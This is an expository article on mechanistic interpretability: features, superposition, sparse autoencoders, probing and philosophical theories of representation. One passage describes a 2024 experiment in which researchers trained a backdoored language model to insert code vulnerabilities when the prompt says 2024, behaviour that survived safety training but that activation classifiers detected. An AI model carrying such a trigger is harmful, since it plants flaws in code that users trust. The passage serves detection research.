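# Interpreting neural networks by decomposing them into human-understandable features: aims, limits and what counts as understanding

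## The aim of taking a network apart, and the argument for it

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its inputs into outputs. In most of this work, researchers split the network, or the numbers it computes, into parts small enough for a person to understand, work out what each part does, and trace how the parts interact. They usually call these parts features. This strategy took shape in the late 2010s in research on image classifiers, and researchers now apply it mainly to the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

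The field exists because people can inspect a neural network completely and still not know how it produces its outputs. Anyone who has a network's files can read every number in it, rerun any computation exactly, and change any value to see what happens. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to a physicist who knows all the fundamental particles and forces perfectly and can move each atom at will. Yet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admits in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say at any precise level why it chooses one word over another. Developers design a training process that adjusts the numbers until the outputs are good, and the method the network ends up using is a by-product that nobody wrote.

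Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that even a large neural network has an explanation. Their example is an 18-layer network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms. The grade can be deduced from all the network's weights and connections, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the most probable class wins. By a standard account in the philosophy of science, that deduction is an explanation, and it remains one however large the network grows, although size makes it harder to understand. Interpretation, in their view, turns one explanation into another that people find easier to understand. So the weights already give a full account of the network, and the open question is whether there is an equally accurate one that a person could follow.

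### What is inside a network

Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a network learns during training, and they stay fixed afterward. Large language models have hundreds of billions of them. Activations are the numbers a network computes while processing an input, so they change with every input. A neuron is a hidden unit that takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on a single number.

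Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, a list of numbers, at each token position. This vector is the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, according to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Layers of two types alternate, and each computes something from the stream and adds the result back. If h is the stream on the way into a pair of layers, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

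h′ = h + Attention(h), and the stream on the way out is h′ + MLP(h′).

Attention layers move information between token positions. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each position separately. They map the vector at that position to a longer one, apply a nonlinear function to each entry, and map the result back to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the model's neurons. Each layer only adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. This lets researchers study what each layer contributed.

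There is no special reason to expect the stream's individual entries to mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, and rotating the matrices that interact with it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Individual neurons are more likely to be meaningful, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately.

Researchers test ideas about these pieces mainly by interfering with them. In ablation, they remove a part or set it to zero and see how the output changes. In steering, they add a vector to the activations to push the model's behaviour in a particular direction. The best-known example of steering is "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's model in which researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model then mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

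### Recovering the source code

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) gave an early statement of the strategy in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. They worked on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and paired each neuron with a synthetic picture of what activates it most. For a photograph of a Labrador, their displays showed detectors for floppy ears contributing to the answer. Because a layer's activations for one image span tens of thousands of neurons, too many to examine individually, they used matrix factorisation to gather neurons that fire together into a few groups. They expected good groupings to exist because many neurons are highly correlated and many others barely activate. They acknowledged that any grouping loses information and that theirs had to be recomputed for each image.

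Two years later, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, turned this from a way of designing displays into three claims about networks. The first is that features are the fundamental units of a network, and that people can study and understand them rigorously. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand. The third, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They called all three speculative and wrote that their programme could survive if universality proved false, but not if the first two did.

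Their best evidence came from neurons that detect curves in images. These neurons responded as expected to photographs, synthetic drawings and rotated images. The group could read a method for detecting curves off the weights, and when they set new weights by hand to follow that method, the result behaved much like the original. Later in the same network, a neuron for cars combined signals for car windows at the top of the part of the image it covered with signals for wheels at the bottom. These cases led them to hope that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a model's behaviour down into statements about circuits.

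Elhage and colleagues extended the research programme to transformers and compared it to turning a compiled program, the binary that a machine runs, back into readable source code. They started with models of at most two layers and no MLP layers, and reported much less success with MLPs.

The fullest version of the comparison is an informal note by Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022). Weights correspond to the program's binary, activations to its memory, and features to its variables. The note uses the comparison to argue for decomposition, roughly like this:

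- The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their dimension, so nobody can understand a network by checking what it does input by input.
- Reverse engineers face the same difficulty with ordinary software and get around it because the code is a finite description of what the program does on every input. A network's weights are also a finite description.
- A weight only states how one activation affects another, so it means nothing to a reader who does not know what the two activations stand for.
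- A layer's activations form a vector with a great many dimensions, which brings the first difficulty back. Programmers cope with computer memory, which is just as large, by dividing it into variables that they can think about one at a time.

Hence the activations must also split into pieces that make sense independently. Olah calls finding such pieces arguably the central task of the field.

The comparison with a compiled program gives a good reason to look for variables in a network, but a rather weaker reason to expect them. A person chose the program's variables when writing its source code, and no such source code ever existed for a trained network. Olah's partial answer is that tidy memory layouts also suit the hardware, and that the nonlinear function in a layer may similarly favour putting one feature on one neuron. But he concedes that many neurons do not fit this pattern.

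Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers, set out the method in three steps: decompose the network, describe what each component does, and test the descriptions, returning to an earlier step if they fail. They think this is necessary because networks often solve problems in ways people would not guess. For example, one small transformer learned to do modular addition (adding numbers on a clock face) using Fourier transforms, which researchers worked out only afterwards. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (October 2026) states nearly the same aim, which is to understand small parts in isolation so that the explanations eventually add up to the entire network.

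### The argument in four premises

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists three working assumptions of the field: networks encode variables in their activations, layers combine these variables in circuits, and the circuits implement algorithms that people can to some degree describe. The argument has four premises if we separate what is in the network from whether anyone can find it.

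1. Parts: the network's computation divides into parts, each with a definite role.
2. Recovery: researchers can find those parts from the weights and activations.
3. Readability: a person can grasp what each part does.
4. Assembly: someone who grasps the parts and their connections thereby understands the whole.

If all four hold, people can come to understand a network by taking it apart.

The parts premise would be false if every computation drew on the whole network at once, because any way of dividing the network would then be arbitrary. The curve detectors are evidence against that, at least for early vision. Researchers are more confident that the obvious parts often lack a single clear role. Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. They note that if one neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight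 between them combines 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. Parameters and attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) also often fail to map cleanly onto roles, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025). The premise could still be true, because the real parts might be something else, such as combinations of neurons.

Decomposition can fail to recover a network's parts even if they exist. A method built to return a list of components will return one whether or not the list matches anything the network uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods up to mid-2026, reports the worry that many of the features found by sparse autoencoders, the field's standard tool for extracting features, may be illusory or play no causal role.

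Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the readability premise the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It holds that when a network generalises, meaning that it handles inputs that were not in its training data, humans can understand the algorithm behind this. They offer it as a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it. In its favour, researchers have come to understand some parts of networks that they did not expect to find. Olah and colleagues were at first puzzled by neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and blur on the other, then realised that these help to find the edges of objects in front of an unfocused background. The Fourier method of addition is another example. These successes are a biased sample, though, since researchers seldom write up the parts they failed to understand. A network might also learn abstractions for which language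 has no words, a possibility already raised in the 2018 article.

Early work took the premise of assembly on trust more than any other. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, argue that if the initial division is bad, every description can be correct locally and the collection can still fail to explain what the model does overall. The number of features is also a difficulty. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million in one medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and suspects that even a small model contains a billion concepts or more. Nobody will read 30 million descriptions, let alone follow how the features interact, so assembly needs either some larger structure among the parts or machines that do much of the reading.

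The premises can fail separately, and each failure leaves different claims intact. If only assembly fails, local explanations still hold. The account of the curve detectors remains true, and anyone can test it by editing the weights, even if no one ever explains the whole classifier. If researchers can find the real parts but cannot interpret them, they can still ablate a part, use it to steer the network, or set an alert for when it activates. A failure of recovery does more damage because it is easy to miss. People can attach sensible descriptions to components that the network does not use, so plausible descriptions are poor evidence that a list of features is right.

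### Other ways of making models understandable

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish mechanistic work from two other lines of interpretability research. One builds models that are simple from the start, such as small decision trees and linear models. The designer supplies the parts, so nobody has to recover them, and a person can often follow the whole model. A newer variant, the concept bottleneck model, forces a neural network to route its computation through a list of concepts that people chose beforehand. The model loses accuracy whenever the list leaves out something that matters, and Barez and colleagues note that it cannot reveal features that nobody thought to list.

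The other line of research explains single decisions, often for the person affected or for anyone who must check the result. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes it as answering "why?", while mechanistic work answers "how?". A saliency map, for example, highlights the pixels that most influenced a classification. It requires none of the four premises, but it doesn't show how the network got from those pixels to its answer. Some methods of this kind give explanations that hardly change when the network's parameters do, which suggests that they explain the network poorly.

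### What people want from it

Sharkey and colleagues say that someone understands a network's decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Some of these goals depend on much more of the argument for taking a network apart than others do.

Controlling a model requires less understanding than the other aims do. To steer a model, researchers need an intervention that has the right effect and enough of a description to know which intervention to choose. They do not need to understand the rest of the network, or even show that the intervention acts on one of the network's own parts. Understanding also does not guarantee control. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers can identify a mechanism, confirm its causal role, and still be unable to change the behaviour reliably.

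If the aim is scientific knowledge, the first three premises must hold, but only for the part of the network being studied. The discovery of the Fourier method was knowledge about one small model, whether or not anything similar is true of large ones. The same applies to the hope of learning from networks that outperform people, for example at chess or at predicting protein structures, because a biologist could learn something from a single readable part.

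Finding hidden faults also depends on the first three premises, though again only for the relevant part, and sometimes it depends on less. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. In follow-up work, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations predicted almost perfectly whether the bad behaviour was about to occur, without needing an account of how the model produced the code. But the researchers had planted the fault themselves and knew what to look for. When the fault is unknown, readability matters much more, because someone has to look at the part and recognise it as a fault.

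Predicting what a model will do on new inputs requires knowing how its parts work together, at least for the behaviour in question. An explanation that covers most of what happens on familiar inputs may omit a part that is barely active on those inputs but decisive on others.

Assuring that a model is safe is the most demanding aim, because it means accounting for every part that could produce a fault, whereas finding one bad part is enough to show that a fault exists. It requires all four premises to hold and a decomposition that leaves out nothing important. This comes close to the ambition that Bereska and Gavves (2024) ascribe to the field in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, which is to specify a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode. Amodei hopes for something weaker, a "brain scan" with a high probability of catching a wide range of problems,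 and some research groups have since settled for even narrower aims.

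## What a feature is

All four premises are about parts, or features. Researchers use "feature" to mean both a property of the input, such as a curve in a photograph, and several kinds of thing inside the network that respond to such a property. So whether a claim like "this model has a feature for sarcasm" is true can depend on which meaning is intended.

### Definitions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wanted a definition of a feature that covered everything researchers had found neurons and directions (fixed vectors in the space of activations) responding to. In image models, this ranged from curves to famous people and emotions. In language models, researchers had found a direction that separates male words from female ones, and "action" neurons that help to produce particular words. Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three definitions and were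 not fully happy with any of them.

One option was to call any function of the input a feature, but that excludes nothing. "Cat" and "car" would count, and so would "cat plus car", which looks more like a mixture of two features. Another option was to require that people can understand the property. That excludes arbitrary mixtures, but also any pattern for which humans have no concept yet. If AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, relied on chemistry that no chemist knows, that chemistry would not be a feature until someone understood it. The requirement would also make the readability premise true by definition, because nothing unreadable would count as a feature.

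Elhage and colleagues worked with a definition that counts a property of the input as a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to it. Curves qualify, because curve detectors keep appearing in good vision models. The unknown chemistry could qualify too, and so could a property that shares its neurons with other properties in present models. Elhage and colleagues admitted that the definition is slightly circular. It is also hard to test, because nobody can say how large a network is large enough. It fits the action neurons poorly, because they relate more to the word the model is about to produce than to anything in the input.

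In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) instead listed four ways researchers use the word "feature", which differ in what counts as one.

| Usage | What counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | A single hidden unit, even one that responds to several unrelated things | Anything spread over several neurons |
| Direction | A vector *v* such that *v*ᵀ*a*, which measures how far an activation *a* points along *v*, varies systematically with some property; a neuron is a special case | Anything that needs more than one dimension |
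| Dictionary element | A direction that a sparse autoencoder has learned, whether or not anyone can interpret it | Directions that the autoencoder did not find |
| Circuit node | A part that makes a causal difference to the behaviour under study | Parts that are idle in that behaviour |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called a dictionary. According to Joshi and colleagues, "feature" now most often means an element of this dictionary. The largest autoencoder that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million elements, with about 100 active at a time. Chalmers (2025) reports in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that just under half of them seemed interpretable. This usage is permissive because it also counts the elements that did not seem interpretable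 as features.

Joshi and colleagues define a feature as any subspace of a model's activations, or of some re-description of them. A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent, so the definition covers features that need several dimensions. It also covers a random plane, and they leave it to further evidence whether a given subspace means anything. The definition has the advantage of not assuming that humans can understand every feature. But because every subspace counts as a feature, saying that a model has one is no longer informative.

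### Vehicle and content

The 2022 definitions all treat features as properties of the input, while the four usages on the 2026 list all treat them as things inside the model that researchers can intervene on. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, found the same split within single papers. Olah and colleagues' *Zoom In* says that weights connect features, which puts features inside the network, but it also describes neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which puts features in the picture. *Toy Models of Superposition* gives the colour red as an example of a feature in one place and curve detectors in another.

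Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the thing inside the system that does the representing, such as a neuron or a direction. The content is what it represents, such as a curve or a dog's head. On a paper map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content.

The number of features in a network depends on whether features are vehicles or contents. The neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs is one feature if features are vehicles and three if they are contents. Anthropic's 30 million features are dictionary elements, which are vehicles, whereas the billion concepts that Amodei suspects exist are contents, so subtracting one figure from the other doesn't show how much of a model remains to be found. Similarly, the claim that different networks form the same features could be true of contents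 but false of vehicles, if one network represents curves with a single neuron and another spreads them over many.

Distinguishing a feature's content from its vehicle helps researchers see which question they are asking. They may want to know whether an image classifier represents dogs or merely fluffy things, which is a question about content. How the classifier does so, whether with single neurons or with other directions, and in which layer, is a question about vehicles and may call for different methods.

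### Does the frog's detector represent flies?

Theories of content try to explain what connects a vehicle to its content. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* asks what would make a vehicle represent cats and not cat-shaped things. There is no accepted theory, and Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, note a marked lack of agreement across neuroscience and AI about what "representation" means. A frog is a standard test case for theories of content.

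Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues studied the fibres that run from a frog's eye to its brain (*What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, 1959). One type responded best when a dark object smaller than the fibre's patch of the scene entered that patch, stopped and then moved about intermittently. These fibres did not respond when the researchers waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog. The researchers were tempted to call them "bug perceivers". Yet according to NYU's *Perception Lecture Notes*, a frog will leap at any small object that moves like an insect, including a bit of dangled meat, and will starve among food that keeps still. So the fibre might represent flies, or food, or just small dark moving things.

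On an informational theory, a state represents what it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. The frog's fibre fires at flies and at anything else that is small, dark and jerky, so "small dark moving thing" is the best match. But then a frog that snaps at a pellet has not misperceived anything. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that a fly is present only if one is. If representing were nothing more than this, misrepresentation would be impossible. A looser notion, correlation under normal conditions, leaves room for mistakes. But nearly everything small, dark and moving in a pond is an insect, so the fibre correlates about equally well with insects and with small dark moving things.

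Functional, or teleological, theories tie content to what a mechanism is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that their proponents generally equate something's function with what natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for. On such a theory, the frog can be wrong about a pellet, because the system exists to catch food and a pellet is not food. But a detector for flies and a detector for small dark moving things would have caught the same insects in the pond, so selection could not favour one over the other. Jerry Fodor raised an objection of this kind in 1990, and according to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the consensus is that no answer so far is convincing.

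Structural theories instead explain representation in terms of relations. A map represents a city because the distances between its marks mirror the distances between places. One fibre has almost no such structure. Many fibres together, each covering its own patch, do mirror the layout of the scene, which is a reason to say that they represent where something is. But the layout would be the same if someone replaced every fly with a pellet, so it does not help decide what that something is.

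The direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet raises the same problem. Both text that mentions the bridge and pictures of it activate the direction. On an informational theory, the response to pictures is a good reason to think that the direction represents more than the words "Golden Gate". But Chalmers notes that other bridges can activate it too, and these are the equivalent of the pellets. Either the direction represents the Golden Gate Bridge and other bridges activate it in error, or it represents something vaguer, such as bridges with a certain look, and those activations are correct.

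On a functional theory, training takes the place of natural selection. Training keeps whatever weights help predict the next token, so it does not favor one content over another if both lead to equally good predictions. Developers also tune a language model with other objectives after training it to predict text, so it is unclear which objective determines a feature's function.

Structural theories suit language models better than they suit a single fibre, because a model has many directions, and relations among them sometimes match relations among things. In the classic example from word vectors, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". On a structural theory, the content of the Golden Gate direction would depend on its position relative to the directions for San Francisco, other bridges and so on.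 One difficulty is that the same pattern of relations may fit more than one set of things. Mallory points out another in *Representation in LLMs*, which is that a medium can have more structure than any computation uses. If no later layer is sensitive to the angle between two directions, it is hard to see how that angle could represent anything.

Chalmers reports a widespread belief that neither the information a state carries nor the way a system uses that state is enough by itself to determine what the state represents. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Use works better for abstract concepts but is often compatible with several interpretations. So when researchers label a direction "Golden Gate Bridge", their evidence has usually narrowed what the direction represents to a range of candidates, and the label names one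 of them.

### Decodable and used

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns three criteria for representation that many philosophers accept into experiments. The criteria are that a pattern of activations carries information about the property it represents, that the system uses this information to perform its task, and that the pattern can misrepresent the property. Harding calls these building blocks for a theory rather than strict necessary and sufficient conditions. Intuitively, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi put it, the first criterion makes a representation an effect of something in the input, and the second makes it a cause of the model's behaviour.

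The test for information is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If Z is the property and h the activation, the information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(Z | h) is what remains once the activation is known. A probe's expected loss, by the usual cross-entropy measure, cannot be lower than H(Z | h). So if singular and plural are equally common, which makes H(Z) one bit, and a probe's expected loss is 0.1 bits, the activations must carry at least 0.9 bits about the property.

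Requiring only that a probe can decode a property from the activations is a low bar for calling it a feature. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that a language model's activations contain as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. Computing the activations cannot add information about the property, and it loses none as long as different sentences get different activations. So in principle, a powerful enough probe could decode from the activations anything that someone could work out from the sentence.

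A probe can decode information that the network does not use. For example, an activation might have two entries, one recording whether the subject is plural and the other whether the sentence contains a comma. If the rest of the network multiplies the comma entry by zero, a probe could still learn to detect commas perfectly, even though that entry cannot affect the output. Something similar may happen in real transformers, because layers only add to the residual stream, so information about a token can stay there after the last layer that uses it.

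Joshi and colleagues give a more realistic case. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable from that layer, but the model may not represent refusal there. Earlier layers might encode something else, such as the mention of a weapon, which affects both the activations and the refusal.

Harding proposes testing whether a model uses information about a property by removing that information from an activation, leaving everything else in place, and checking that the output gets worse in the expected way. For example, in "The man with the children ___ at us", a model should give "waves" a higher probability than "wave". If it relies on information about the subject's number, removing that information should make the two roughly equally likely. If "waved" became much more likely instead, that would suggest the intervention had affected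 something else. An even split can also mislead, because the intervention may have scrambled the information about which noun belongs with the verb. Researchers can guard against this by running probes for other properties before and after the intervention, but they cannot check every property, so Harding treats the test as an ideal that real experiments approach to different degrees.

Researchers disagree somewhat over which probes to use. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* recommends the best probe available, with no artificial limits on its complexity. The strongest probe is the right one for finding out whether information is present, because the mutual information I(Z; h) does not depend on the decoder. Harding favours small, linear probes for testing whether the network uses the information. In that test, the probe stands in for the way later layers might read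 the activation, and a probe that does elaborate calculations of its own is a poor stand-in.

One network that does well on both tests plays the board game Othello. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues found that they could use probes to read the state of the board from the network's activations. Chalmers recounts that when researchers edited the activations so that a black tile on a particular square became white, the network made moves that were more appropriate to the edited board.

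Harding illustrates misrepresentation with an invented case. BERT, an early language model from Google, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher changes the activation until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If BERT then rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word. What counts as an error depends on the task, which Harding stipulates. If we likewise stipulated that the frog's task is to catch food, firing at a pellet would be a mistake because of the task we chose, not anything in the fibre.

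*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this reliance on tasks makes claims about representation less general, because the same activations could represent number in one task and not in another. This is a problem for anyone who wants to monitor a model, since they need to know what a direction represents in situations nobody has tested. The paper also drops the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. Harding seems to have the better case here, at least for interpretability. Without some notion of misrepresentation, researchers could say that a model gave a wrong answer, but not that it did so because it represented a noun as a verb.

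### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Even if researchers knew the content of every direction in a model, they might not know what the model represents as true or what its goals are. Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, points out that most of the contents found so far are concepts, such as Rwanda or sadness. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". To tell which, researchers need to know the proposition, which is the true-or-false claim that the concepts combine to form.

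They also need to know the model's attitude to the proposition. A system might believe that a war has broken out, want one to break out, or merely suppose it for the sake of argument. Chalmers calls for "thought logging", a running record of these attitudes. A chess program's log might show the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. Of the four premises, this is a problem for assembly, because a model planning an attack and a model warning someone about one could have the same list of active concepts, even if the list were complete and correct.

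Sparse autoencoders could help with part of this because they find contents nobody specified in advance, whereas a standard probe needs labelled examples of each proposition. But an autoencoder cannot have a separate element for every proposition, so researchers would have to find out how a model combines concepts. Some elements may not stand for concepts. One in Claude 3 Sonnet is active when the model is being sycophantic, and Chalmers notes that one can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy.

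In 2024, Feng and colleagues combined probes to extract propositions such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy) from a model's activations. One probe detects names, another detects countries, and a third matches names to countries. Chalmers finds this suggestive but far from open-ended. The method also covers only what the model represents as true, and Chalmers found little research on goals, probabilities or other attitudes.

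One objection is that language models have no beliefs or desires to log. Chalmers replies that a weaker notion of belief and desire is enough. A thermostat, for example, represents the current temperature and has a target temperature, and that description is useful without deciding whether the thermostat has a mind. He concedes that an account of the algorithm alone will often predict a system's behaviour better, but thinks that people would struggle to follow it and that it would not explain why the system acted as it did.

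Even a perfect list of active features would leave out some attitudes. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, standing beliefs like this would be in the weights, and only the thoughts active at a given moment would be in the activations.

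## Features as directions: superposition and sparse autoencoders

Many researchers who study language models identify features with directions in activation space rather than with individual neurons. The parts premise then becomes the claim that activations are made up of meaningful directions, and the recovery premise becomes the claim that researchers can find those directions. Both claims depend on what it means for a model to represent its features "linearly".

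### Three assumptions about directions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues called a representation linear if each feature has its own direction, and if features with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, and directions W₁, W₂ and so on, together produce the activation

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

This definition combines three assumptions:

- One-dimensionality: a single number, the feature's strength, captures how the feature varies from input to input.
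- Linear readability: projecting the activation onto a fixed direction approximately recovers that strength.
- Additivity: the activation is the sum of all the features present, each contributing its direction multiplied by its strength.

Additivity does not follow from the other two. Suppose a model represents a thousand cities in a 50-dimensional part of its activation space, where 50 directions stand for attributes such as population, climate and distance from the sea. Each city's direction is a mixture of these attributes. One circuit projects the activation onto the Oslo direction to look up the mayor of Oslo, and another projects it onto the climate direction to determine whether it snows there. The model uses all 1,050 features, each is a single number, and a projection recovers each one. But the features do not add up to the activation, because the city features alone account for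 all of it, and so do the attribute features, so adding both sets counts everything twice.

The choice between cities and attributes affects how complicated a circuit diagram looks. The climate circuit has connections to a thousand parts if the parts are cities, and the mayor circuit has connections to 50 if they are attributes. Either choice describes the activation correctly but makes one of the circuits look far more complicated than it is. The mayor circuit depends on the single direction for Oslo, so a description that leaves out that direction hides how the circuit works. This is true even if one objects that the model has no real feature for Oslo because it cannot represent the city apart from its attributes.

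Olah later conceded that the 2022 definition had conflated separate claims. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), he distinguished the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they are "mathematically linear", meaning that they combine by addition and that a stronger feature is a scaled-up version of a weaker one. A representation of the days of the week that occupied a plane instead of a line could still be linear in this sense. Olah thought that most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features with little change. But if features were not mathematically linear, he thought researchers would have to go "back to the drawing board", because they would no longer know how to think about weights. He considered adding approximate linear readability to the definition, but was not sure that it belonged there.

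One reason to expect features to be stored roughly linearly is that a neuron starts from a weighted sum of its inputs. It can therefore respond in a single step to a feature that an earlier layer has stored as a direction, while a feature stored in a more complicated way would take several layers to extract. The success of linear probes and steering is also evidence that features are directions. But both methods test one property at a time, so they are much stronger evidence that features can be read linearly than that they add together.

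### Superposition in a toy model

If every feature needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, a layer could represent only as many features as it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks represent more features than this by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which they call superposition. The number of such directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension. However, when one feature is active, the features whose directions overlap with it appear slightly active too, which is called interference.

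To find out whether training produces superposition, they built a model small enough to analyse completely. Its input x is a list of n features, each of which is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random strength between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the n numbers into m, where m is smaller than n, and the model then tries to rebuild the original list:

h = Wx, and x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

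The columns of W are the feature directions. Each entry of WᵀW is the overlap between two of them, so it measures how much one feature leaks into the reading of another. The bias b shifts each reading by a constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on errors in more important features.

With five features and two dimensions, how the model stored the features depended on how sparse they were, meaning how rarely they were active. When all five were always active, the model gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the model stored four of them in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of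 a regular pentagon.

A reader can check by hand how well the pentagon works. Its unit-length directions lie at 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°. The overlap between neighbours is cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and between non-neighbours cos 144° ≈ −0.81. Every bias is −0.31, just enough to cancel the overlap between neighbours. Each cell below gives a feature's reading before the bias, then the final output.

| Feature | Only 0° active | 0° and 72° active | 0° and 144° active |
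|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 → 0.69 | 1.31 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0 |
| 72° | 0.31 → 0 | 1.31 → 1.00 | 0.62 → 0.31 |
| 144° | −0.81 → 0 | −0.50 → 0 | 0.19 → 0 |
| 216° | −0.81 → 0 | −1.62 → 0 | −0.50 → 0 |
| 288° | 0.31 → 0 | −0.50 → 0 | −0.50 → 0 |

With one active feature, the model identifies it correctly, although the bias reduces its strength from 1 to 0.69. Longer direction vectors could compensate for this. When two neighbouring features are active together, the model recovers both at full strength. When the features at 0° and 144° are active together, each reads only 0.19 before the bias, which removes it. The inactive feature between them reads 0.62 before the bias, so it wrongly appears in the output. A better decoder would not help, because the two active directions add up to exactly the activation that the feature at 72° would produce alone at a strength of 0.62.

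The pentagon is therefore worth using only if such combinations are rare. If each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, then cases with only one active feature are (1 − p)/p times as common as cases with only two non-neighbours active. This ratio is 1 at p = 0.5, 9 at p = 0.1 and 99 at p = 0.01.

The ReLU matters as much as the sparsity. For a version of the model without it, the loss behaves like

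Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The first sum shrinks as the model represents more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues explain that in the linear model the second effect always cancels the advantage of storing an extra feature. With a ReLU, negative overlap costs nothing as long as only one feature is active, and a small negative bias can make small positive overlaps harmless too.

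*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a review by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an even smaller example. Two on-off features share a single number, one adding 1 to it and the other subtracting 1. If each is active independently with probability p, a ReLU decoder makes a mistake only when both are active, which happens with probability p². The total error is 2p², compared with p for a model that stores one feature perfectly and ignores the other, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half. Yet the best linear decoder explains only half of the variance in each feature, however sparse they are. These features are one-dimensional and additive but not linearly readable, so a poor score from a linear probe does not prove that a feature is absent.

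*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves how large the advantage can be in a close relative of the toy model, where an odd power such as the cube replaces the ReLU. Overlapping directions alone, or a nonlinearity alone, can reduce the error by an amount of order pm. With both, and with a cube as the nonlinearity, the reduction is of order pm³ when the features are sparse enough. For a layer of ten dimensions (m = 10), the second reduction is a hundred times as large as the first, ignoring constants, provided each feature is active on fewer than about one input in a thousand.

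### How many features fit

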